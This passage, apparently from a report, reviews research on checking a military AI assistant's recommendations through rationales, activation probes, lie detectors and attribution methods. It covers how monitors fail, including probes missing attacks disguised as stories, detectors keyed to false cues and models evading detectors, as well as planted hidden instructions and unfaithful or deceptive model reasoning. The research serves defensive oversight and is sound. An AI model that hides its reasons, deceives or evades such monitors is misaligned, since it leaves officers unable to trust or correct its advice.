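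Five of the nine models could run with or without explicit reasoning. With it, their quality scores rose by an average of 0.02 and their legal compliance by 3.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.84 to 0.85 on quality and from 92% to 94.5% on compliance. Li and colleagues call explicit reasoning a "highly effective structural safeguard", which seems generous for gains of this size. In a validation sample of 27 cases, judges working from the expert checklists agreed with human experts about 89% of the time, so their error rate of about 11% was well above the 3.8-point gain in compliance. The gain could still be real if the judges made the same errors with and without explicit reasoning. All three judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the nine models under test.

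Li and colleagues read the reasoning and concluded that it works like a checklist. A model that has written out a check for protected sites is less likely to recommend striking one by accident. This benefit is plausible and doesn't require the reasoning to be faithful. The model might write "the building is not a hospital", avoid an unlawful recommendation as a result, and still have chosen the building because of an old map it never mentions.

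In Lanham and colleagues' tests, how much reasoning improved accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the answers depended on it. On a test of logic, reasoning improved accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other test except algebra. On a text-completion task, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, but the answers depended on it more than they did on several tests where it helped. WARBENCH compares scores with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether a plan was based on its stated reasons. A tester could check this by changing "the building is not a hospital" to "the building is a hospital" in the model's reasoning and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

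### What gets left out

In another WARBENCH experiment, Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical information with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, and Claude Opus 4.6's quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Removing the same share of information reduced it only to 0.74. They found that models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the conflict. A rationale for such a choice could describe the chosen version accurately and still leave the officer unaware that another report contradicted it.

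Some omissions are easier to catch. If the assistant recommended the listing without mentioning that the drone video had failed to open, a reviewer could catch the omission by checking an ordinary log of which files opened, without looking at activations.

### Whether models can observe themselves

Rationales would deserve more trust if models could detect and report their own internal states. Several studies have claimed that they can, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) disputes two kinds of evidence for this. To count as introspection in the paper, a report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input alone. It must also come from a representation of the internal state, not just a reaction to it. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold would often be right, but it would fail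 the second condition because it only reacts to the state.

In the first kind of study, researchers sort sentences into two groups by the activations they produce in a model, show the model some labeled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the input, before the model's first layer processes it, and it did as well as the model or better. Success on this task therefore need not mean that a model has access to its own activations. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always choosing the more common group.

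The second kind of experiment comes from Anthropic, where a researcher added the activation pattern for a concept to Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. They sometimes did. Singh and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompt pushes a model towards a concept and nobody alters its activations. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in this case too, which suggests that they were responding to something unusual rather than to the tampering itself. Outsiders have no access to the Claude model from the original study, so the result casts doubt on that study without refuting it.

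Plunkett and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models could then report those weights accurately. Singh and colleagues accept that the controls were strong, but note that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing a decision as it happened. This distinction matters to an officer, whether or not accurate reports count as introspection in the strict sense, because a model might correctly report that it tends to give old maps a lot of weight and still be wrong about whether it did so for a particular building.

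### What an inspection tool would have to match

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that rationales are useful even though their faithfulness is in doubt, and suggests treating them as arguments for people to weigh. A medical model could give the evidence for and against each diagnosis and let the doctor choose. The command-post assistant could do the same with reasons for and against the listing. The paper also warns that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and notes that people often find rationales convincing when the answer is wrong. This warning matters most when an officer reads the rationale as a report on the model rather than as an argument about the building.

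A model can produce a rationale in seconds, even if it is a commercial model whose internals the customer can't see. By contrast, Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that attribution methods require a lot of computation on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that tools for reading internals usually need an expert to interpret their output.

The explanations that models write for users are readable. Mayne and colleagues compared them with full chains of thought in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722, yet the explanations were better for predicting the models' behaviour, perhaps because the models had to pick out what mattered.

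A rationale also addresses the specific case, so the officer can use it to decide which reports to open first. The officer can then ask about the map, although the answer will be another rationale with the same weaknesses. A tool that showed only that the map contributed 60% of the recommendation would expose an omission in the rationale, but the officer would still have to work out what on the map made the building look like a headquarters.

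## Experiments with probes that read a property from a model's internals

A probe outputs one number about one property that somebody chose in advance. This is much shorter than a rationale, so an officer can read it at a glance. Testers can measure how often it is right in cases where they know the true answers. Researchers have tried probes on requests for help with cyber attacks, on lies, and on wrong answers to exam questions. None of these experiments used military recommendations, so a headquarters can mainly learn from them how probes tend to succeed and fail.

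### How to build a probe

Suppose assurance staff want a probe for outdated maps. They gather a few hundred cases in which they already know whether the map is out of date, run the model on each, and save its activation at one layer, often for the last token. That activation, h, is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The probe has a weight for each of them (the list w) and a constant, b, and it calculates a score:

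p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any total into a score between 0 and 1. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts the weights until outdated maps score close to 1 and current maps close to 0. The staff train a probe on each of several layers and keep the layer whose probe does best on cases they left out of training. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) built a probe this way from 100 maths problems to predict whether a model's answer was wrong (*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*).

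Someone must also choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, the probe catches more outdated maps but also flags more current ones. Researchers use a measure called AUROC to compare probes without choosing a threshold. For a probe that predicts correctness, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines it as the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank cases in the wrong order.

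### What a high score means

A high score means the activation resembles those from the training cases with outdated maps. The model may represent the map as outdated, or the probe may be responding to a false cue, such as the archive's name in the earlier example. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. For example, a flexible enough probe might compare the map's date with the mission's date, even though the model never did.

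An accurate probe reading doesn't show whether the property affected the recommendation. The assistant at the command post could represent the map as outdated and rely on it anyway, or ignore the map altogether. Researchers test for an effect by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes. When Yuan and colleagues subtracted their probe's error pattern from the activations of two models, accuracy rose by at most four percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six points. Mixing that model's activations equally with those from a correct attempt reduced its accuracy from 65% to zero.

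Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. However, the blending result may show only that so crude an intervention breaks the model, so the signal could still play some part in how the model works. An accurate signal is enough for an officer who wants a warning, whether or not the model uses it. But a probe's score can't show that the model uses what the probe reads, and an investigator would need evidence of that to establish whether the map drove the recommendation.

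### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) provides the best evidence that probes work outside the laboratory. It describes probes that flag users' requests for help with cyber attacks. These requests are hard to identify because they resemble those of people defending their own systems. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled many of the examples.

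The probes did well on short prompts like those in their training data, but the older designs failed on prompts of around 900,000 tokens. In these, the researchers had placed a harmful request before, after or between large bodies of computer code. The simplest design calculates a score for every token and averages them. A 90-token request in a 900,000-token prompt has one ten-thousandth of the weight in that average, so the result mostly reflects the harmless code. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, had a similar problem. The new designs use the highest score for any single token or any stretch of ten tokens.

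| Design | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it used 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The team therefore chose the ten-token design for further tests.

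They then paired the probe with a prompted classifier, a language model asked to judge whether the user's prompt is harmful. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to the classifier. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, and one such pairing beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide. When another model disguised the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Google has since used these findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

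A headquarters could copy the pairing, but it should take note of the failure. Staff who tested a probe only on cases with four short reports would have no warning that it might stop working when an analyst loads a thousand pages. The Gemini probes also detect a property of the input, which a careful reader of the prompt could identify too. Consistent with Denamganaï's argument, their main advantage over reading the text is that they need little compute. They are not evidence that activations reveal reasons a model has left out of its rationale.

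### Why one lie detector isn't enough

Lie detectors come closer to addressing that problem. Researchers commonly pair the same factual statements with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be deceptive, then train a probe to distinguish the model's activations in the two cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which such probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in their training data. Lie detectors have performed much worse in tests on a wider range of lies.

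In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of probe on ten datasets with Google's Gemma 2 9B model. It scored 0.984 when the model had explicit instructions to lie in a game, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set of questions where the model's role created pressure to lie about facts. Its average across the ten datasets was 0.689. They then wrote dozens of other pairs of instructions, many aimed at one kind of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. The best single probe raised the average only to 0.721, while choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

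That last figure relies on hindsight, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. On artificial examples of 16 known kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of them. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and build probes for those.

In one case, the model played a spokesperson for Boeing with orders to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model told the truth, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe responds when a model departs from what its role calls for. If so, a probe might also flag an assistant that has instructions to support the commander's plan but admits that the plan has a flaw.

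von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined such false cues more directly. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them from the ordinary assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated true from false answers well, with scores of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer came with instructions to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character instructions, one probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328.

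A simpler test shows one of the cues. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception had done badly on the original role-play answers. The earlier probes had largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions.

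Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe with added examples in which the instructions call for the wrong answer, and it scored 0.976 on the role-play test with shared instructions. This is an improvement, but they designed the added examples with these cues in mind. On a newer model, one of the earlier probes passed all three of their tests for false cues almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 on the role-play test, so there is probably at least one more false cue to find. Wargamers who ask a model to play an enemy commander should be especially careful with these probes.

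### Lies that nobody ordered

In these experiments, models told most of their lies because they were instructed to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated these from lies that the models told unprompted. The detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed lies and between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous ones, which matter more to a headquarters. The labels may also be unreliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) present evidence that some models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly contradict, so a detector may fail on such a model because there was no lie to detect.

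Probes also lose accuracy when the subject changes. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using one dataset at a time. The probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others, and six of the 30 pairings of training and test datasets scored below chance.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) offers a partial explanation. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about concealed insider trading, and 0.606 on a test of deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on data from those tests scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information, but training on role-play had fitted the probe to the wrong pattern. Assurance staff could detect deception fairly well if they have examples of the kind they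 fear, but it is harder to prepare for a kind that nobody has seen yet.

### Reading a model's uncertainty

Honest mistakes are probably a more common problem than lies, and a probe that detects them would be the easiest kind for an operator to use. Many assistants will write that they are "90% confident" if asked. A probe's estimate could replace that figure without changing anything else on the screen.

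Yuan and colleagues compared a probe with the model's written confidence on 200 maths problems, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. The probe's AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones was 0.953, against 0.674 for written confidence. On a five-point scale, the model's confidence averaged 4.55 for wrong answers and 4.87 for correct ones, so a reader could hardly use it to tell them apart. Asking the model five times and checking whether its answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.823 and took five times the computation of one answer.

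The probe scored below the headline figure in other tests. In another of their analyses, on 89 solutions by the same model, it scored 0.80. On separate problems, it scored 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.811 for Llama 3.1 8B. Yuan and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-3B attempt each problem 12 times and used the probe to choose the most promising attempt, which was correct 62% of the time. Taking the most common answer was correct 75% of the time. The probe may therefore be better at recognising hard problems than at telling a good attempt from a bad one. A warning that a building is hard to classify would still help an officer decide where to spend time, but it would give the officer little evidence about whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

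Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why written confidence is such a poor guide to accuracy. They asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each question 50 times and recorded how often the answer was right. They trained one probe to predict this success rate from activations before the model began to answer, and another to predict the confidence the model would state. They compared the two probes' weights in Qwen2.5-7B and found them almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean that they pointed the same way). The model's activations contained information about its likely success, but its stated confidence drew on something else.

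They then adjusted the activations to move the model's stated confidence towards the first probe's estimate. On maths problems, this cut calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 35.1 to 3.3 points for Mistral 7B, from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen and from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama. An operator's display could show the probe's estimate without the adjustment. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that activations hold information about confidence that models don't fully express in words.

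Other comparisons give probes a much smaller lead, or none:

- Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, got 0.81 from a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, got 0.77.
- *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) set a probe for reliance on misleading shortcuts in physics problems against a measure of how widely a model spreads its bets over possible next words. The scores were about 0.76 and 0.73, too close to separate on 135 groups of problems.
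- In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations just before the answer scored 0.59 for Gemma 3 27B, and a corrected version of the model's own answer probabilities scored 0.62.
- Written confidence can also be better than it was for Yuan and colleagues. It scored 0.74 in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), almost level with the 0.76 for answer probabilities.

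A model's activations usually predict its errors better than its stated confidence does, but often not much better than simpler signals do. *Confidence Without Cause* recommends comparing a probe with the best method that doesn't need access to the model's internals, and a buyer should ask for that comparison.

A probe with a good AUROC can also miss many errors. Subhnil and colleagues counted an error as missed if their probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being correct. The probe missed 81% of the cases in which one bad step had ruined the reasoning, and 47% of those in which another attempt might have succeeded. No single probe they tested located the bad step better than a rule based on text length. An officer would learn that a recommendation is doubtful but not which report to open, whereas a rationale at least suggests where to start.

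### Fifty-nine alarms, nine of them real

The value of an alarm depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are flawed, and a probe catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The probe flags 9 of the 10 flawed recommendations and about 50 of the 990 sound ones. The officer therefore gets about 59 alarms, of which only about 15% are real.

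| Flawed recommendations in 1,000 | Share of flawed ones caught | Share of sound ones wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 300 | 90% | 5% | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 10 | 47% | 1% | about 5 | about 10 | 32% |

The probe in the first row is still useful. If a proper check of one recommendation takes ten minutes, checking all 1,000 takes about 167 hours, while checking only the 59 the probe flags takes about ten hours and finds nine of the ten flaws. But officers who find five false alarms for every real one may stop checking. They might also be less careful with the other 941 recommendations, one of which is flawed.

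The third row uses a result from Al Zami and colleagues. When they allowed each of six lie detectors to flag 1% of honest answers, the best caught 47% of the lies. In one dataset, a probe ranked the lies well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold they had set on ordinary conversations. The lies mostly scored higher than the honest answers in that dataset, but they all scored below the threshold. A headquarters would need to set the threshold on the kind of material it handles.

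A second check can remove many false alarms, as the prompted classifier does for Gemini. Suppose the 59 alarms go to a reviewer who catches 80% of flawed recommendations and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If the reviewer and the probe make their mistakes independently, about 17 alarms remain, 7 of them real. But three of the ten flawed recommendations now go undetected.

### Where military labels would come from

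All of these probes depend on labelled examples, and armed forces may have few good ones. A small number can be enough, as Yuan and colleagues reached 0.956 with 20 maths problems, but knowing the right answers is difficult. Miao and Ungar could count how often a model was right because their questions had an answer key, and they acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need a different target for the probe.

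Forces may never learn whether a building was a command post. They are most likely to find out about buildings they search or strike, so buildings the assistant advised against striking would be scarce in the training data. Exercises have known answers, but a probe trained on them could learn the habits of the exercise writers, as the lie detectors learned to recognise instructions.

One way to manage with fewer labels is to ask the model a question and probe the resulting activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, and recommend it when there is computing time to spare. They found that just asking the model was a reasonable alternative when no labels were available, but probes did substantially better with enough training data. In the command post, staff could ask the model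 whether any source is out of date and train a probe on the activations instead of relying on the written reply.

Testers can also create labels by planting the fault themselves, for example by putting an old map into half of their test cases. These labels are reliable and easy to produce, but they mostly cover faults that testers could also catch by checking a date. Whether the map changed the recommendation matters more, and to label that, testers would have to rerun each case without the map.

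A probe that passes its tests may fail after the model is trained further. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes scored an average of 0.376 on unfamiliar subjects after further training of four models, even though the training had never targeted the probes. Models may also learn to evade a detector that developers train them against. Assurance staff would therefore need to keep labelled cases that the vendor has never seen and retest the probe on them after every model update.

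## Experiments that trace a recommendation to its inputs and internal steps

Unlike a probe, an attribution method can give an officer a hint about which of the four reports to open. Input attribution estimates how much each report influenced the recommendation, usually by rerunning the model on altered prompts. Internal attribution traces the model's internal steps from the reports to the recommendation.

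### Removing one report at a time

Deleting one report at a time, which researchers call a leave-one-out test, gives each report a score. The tester records the probability that the assistant recommends listing the building, first with all four reports and then with each one missing. Probabilities have little room to move near 0% and 100%, so researchers often convert them to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

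A report's score is the amount by which the log-odds fall without it. The command post might give these invented results:

| Report removed | Log-odds | Fall | Probability of recommending the listing | Cited in the rationale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | – | 90% | – |
| Radio intercept | 1.9 | 0.3 | 87% | Yes |
| Drone video | 2.0 | 0.2 | 88% | Yes |
| Informant's statement | 0.1 | 2.1 | 52% | No |
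| Old map | 2.1 | 0.1 | 89% | No |

A fall of 2.1 takes the odds from 9 to 1 down to roughly even. The rationale cites the intercept and the video, but the assistant would very probably have recommended the listing without either one. The informant's statement, which the rationale leaves out, made most of the difference. The officer now has a reason to find out who the informant is and when they last saw the building. The test doesn't show whether the informant is wrong or what in the statement influenced the model.

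Removal tests need no access to a model's internals, so a headquarters can run them on a commercial model as long as it controls what the model receives. If the vendor doesn't reveal probabilities, the tester can run each version of the input 100 times and count how often the model makes the recommendation. Chance could easily explain a drop from 90 to 87, but not a drop from about 90 to about 52.

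Published tests usually measure the probability that the model writes its original answer word for word. Deleting a report from the input can lower that probability by changing only the wording of the recommendation, so a headquarters would do better to have the assistant end with a plain yes or no and measure the probability of that answer.

### Scoring long documents

Testing each input separately takes only four extra runs for four reports, but several hundred for a file of several hundred sentences. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of runs. The software deletes each sentence with a probability of one half, measures how likely the model is to give its original answer from what remains, and repeats this with other random deletions. It then fits a weight to each sentence so that the sum of the remaining sentences' weights predicts that likelihood.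 Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough to score a text of 98 sentences.

Good scores should predict what happens when someone really deletes text. Let τᵢ be the score of sentence i, and let vᵢ be 1 if the sentence stays and 0 if it goes. The prediction for one deletion is then:

prediction = τ₁v₁ + τ₂v₂ + … + τₙvₙ

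The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares the ranking of these predictions with the ranking of the model's actual probabilities over many random deletions. A perfect match gives 1, and no relation gives 0. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured it on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using two sets of questions and one of news articles:

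| Method | How it scores a passage | LDS, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Fits weights to random deletions | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| AttriBoT | Approximates leave-one-out at lower cost | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| TracLLM | Searches long texts with leave-one-out scores | 0.64 to 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | Combines averaged contributions with a search for similar activations | 0.11 to 0.56 |

The best methods therefore predict the effects of real removals well. But the LDS favours ContextCite, which learns its weights from the same kind of random deletion that the LDS uses as a test. Trinh and colleagues also checked whether the top-ranked passages were enough to answer correctly on their own, and whether accuracy fell without them. TracLLM did best on this combined measure in seven of nine comparisons. For the single top passage on Qwen3 8B, it scored 0.62 and ContextCite scored 0.33. An officer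 who uses two reputable tools may well see different paragraphs ranked highest.

Gradient scores don't require deletions. The software calculates how much the answer's probability would change if the numbers representing each token changed very slightly, then adds up the results for each sentence. This is quick, but a tiny change and a deletion can have very different effects. If the informant's statement leaves the assistant almost certain, weakening it slightly may change nothing, while deleting it changes a great deal. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, warn that estimates of this kind can understate the effect of deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat gradient scores in all their tests. They also averaged the model's attention weights, which govern how strongly it draws on each earlier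 token. The averages did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Attention weights become more useful when software learns which ones to rely on. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) deleted parts of the text in 2,000 examples to learn how well each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, predicts the effect of a deletion. The training took about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new answer then took less than half as long as a single run and was about as accurate as fitting the results of many deletions for each case. The method can also score sentences in a model's chain of thought, so a reviewer could see which of them influenced the final answer. Unlike plain deletion, it needs access to the model's internals.

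Liaw and colleagues offer a guarantee for very long prompts. If the model's output changes smoothly enough as software gradually masks parts of the prompt, the number of runs needed depends on the error the tester will accept, not on the prompt's length. Halving that error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. The method would suit a thousand-page file, but the language model in their experiment had only 1 billion parameters.

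These tools can also expose sabotage. An enemy might plant a document containing hidden instructions to the assistant, and the assistant's rationale would be unlikely to mention them. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues put such instructions into a model's source text and the attack worked, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

### When reports repeat each other

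Suppose the file also contains a daily intelligence summary that repeats the informant's claim without naming the source. Deleting either the statement or the summary now lowers the log-odds by only 0.1, because the other still contains the claim. Deleting both lowers them by 2.1. Deleting any single report lowers them by no more than 0.3, so an officer might think the recommendation has broad support when it still depends on one informant's claim.

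In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of 154 questions about long documents with charts and tables, and found that 19.5% required a fact that also appeared outside the passages marked as evidence. This was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports, which often restate their figures. Military files probably repeat many facts too, because each level of command summarises reports from the level below.

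They then took questions that the models had answered correctly and whose relevant facts appeared more than once. When they covered only the marked passage, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every copy of the fact. So for 41% to 56% of the answers, covering only the marked passage failed to reveal that the answer depended on the fact. The four models included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so the problem isn't limited to older models. Each figure is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect was large in all four models.

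ContextCite has a milder version of the same fault. When a fact had copies, the marked passage received about a third of the usual score because the fitted weights split the credit. Shapley values, from game theory, also split it, by averaging a report's effect over every order in which the reports could be added. The informant's statement adds 2.0 if it comes before the summary and 0.1 if it comes after, so it scores 1.05, and so does the summary. An analyst couldn't tell from either score that one of the two would have been enough. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. Five reports have 32 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

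*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores combinations of passages directly, which can reveal that two passages duplicate each other or matter only together. These scores matched the models' real outputs about 15% to 25% better than one score per passage did. The method requires more computation, since its formula gives between 768 and 3,072 runs for a text of 64 sentences.

With five reports, a tester can run all 32 combinations of them. In longer files, the tester could delete every copy of a claim at once. Yuan, Yao and colleagues automated the search for copies, which closed 78% of the gap between covering one passage and covering them all, but across whole documents the search found only about 55% of the pages with copies. Removing the copies also can't show which one the model used, but that rarely matters to the officer, who needs to know that both copies come from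 the same informant.

### Citations and facts from training

Many assistants attach citations to their statements. The model writes these citations itself, so they are part of its self-generated rationale, though they resemble input attribution. A cited report can support a claim without having caused the model to make it.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's cited claims came from the documents it had received or from its training. They chose a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the documents, replaced it with a false value throughout the documents, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the documents, while one that repeated the original had answered from its training. Among claims they could classify, the share that came from training ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, with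 half a billion parameters, to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from training carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the documents. Software that checks whether a cited passage supports a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of claim. Leave-one-out scores did only a little better, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. The best method compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the documents, and its AUROC averaged 0.79. Abbas and colleagues don't consider even this method accurate enough to act on.

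The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of answers that came from training was 4.6% when the date was wrong by two to five years and 16.3% when it was wrong by more than a century. In about a quarter of its records, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave both the document's date and the date from its training and noted that the source seemed wrong, which is more useful than giving either date alone.

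The questions came from Wikipedia, which models are trained on. A model can't have learned about yesterday's intercept during training, but it may well have learned that a particular building was an army headquarters in an earlier war. Testers could change the dates of that earlier use in all four reports. If the assistant gave the original dates and cited the map, the citation would be unfaithful.

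Knowledge from training also distorts removal scores. Trinh and colleagues trained models further on some documents and scored passages from them. The rankings before and after this training overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. They also adapted the four methods to detect whether a passage's information was already in the model's weights, but none scored above 0.52 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. If the map scores 0.1, it may be irrelevant, or the model may have learned the same fact during training. A tester can roughly check what the model already knows by removing all the reports and asking about the building by name.

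### Breaking activations into features

Removal shows that the informant's statement mattered, but not how the model used it. The model might have responded to the claim that a commander sleeps in the building, or merely to the word "headquarters". To investigate, researchers first have to break the model's activations into parts they can understand. Individual neurons are poor candidates because each tends to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

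A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation, h, as a much longer list of features, f, and then rebuilds the activation from them as ĥ:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to reduce the following loss, in which λ sets the penalty for using features:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

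The first term keeps the rebuilt activation close to the original, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "military headquarters". The label is a guess about what those texts have in common. Unlike with a probe, researchers don't have to choose the property beforehand, so a sparse autoencoder may reveal an influence that no one thought to look for.

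### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* paper of 2025 connected such features into graphs of a model's computation, using an 18-layer language model. The method replaces the model's MLPs, the parts that process each token separately, with components called transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what an MLP will output. The software then calculates how much each active feature contributes to later ones. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the calculation for a source feature s and a target t:

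contribution of s to t = (activity of s) × (influence of s on t)

In the command post example, a graph might run from the word "commander" in the informant's statement, through a feature for military leaders and another for headquarters, to the words "command post". The earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly with memorised patterns came from graphs like this.

A graph leaves out parts of the model's computation. Transcoders reproduce the MLPs imperfectly, so researchers add the difference back as an error term, which restores the original output but is itself unexplained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the method also holds the attention patterns fixed. Attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, so a graph can show how the informant's statement affected the answer without showing why the model drew on that statement instead of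 the map. An investigator may want to know that reason when reports conflict.

Researchers also prune the graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps at most 7,500 features, partly because larger graphs strain memory. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, starts with the 4,096 most influential features, then prunes the graph to retain 80% of the nodes' influence and 95% of the links' influence. Pruning could remove a minor influence, such as a small contribution from the map.

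The developers of circuit tracing got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were among the successes. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding one graph took a person a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words, whereas four intelligence reports could easily contain 2,000 words. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models, but customers can't use it on a closed model without access to its internals.

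To reduce the labour, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to group and label the features, and the results are already useful on 15 reference graphs from one model. The grouping ignores where in the prompt each feature is active, so it could merge a "headquarters" feature from the map with one from the informant's statement. The method also puts text from a language model back into the explanation. Another attempt, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, limits its claims to short factual prompts on a model with 2 billion parameters.

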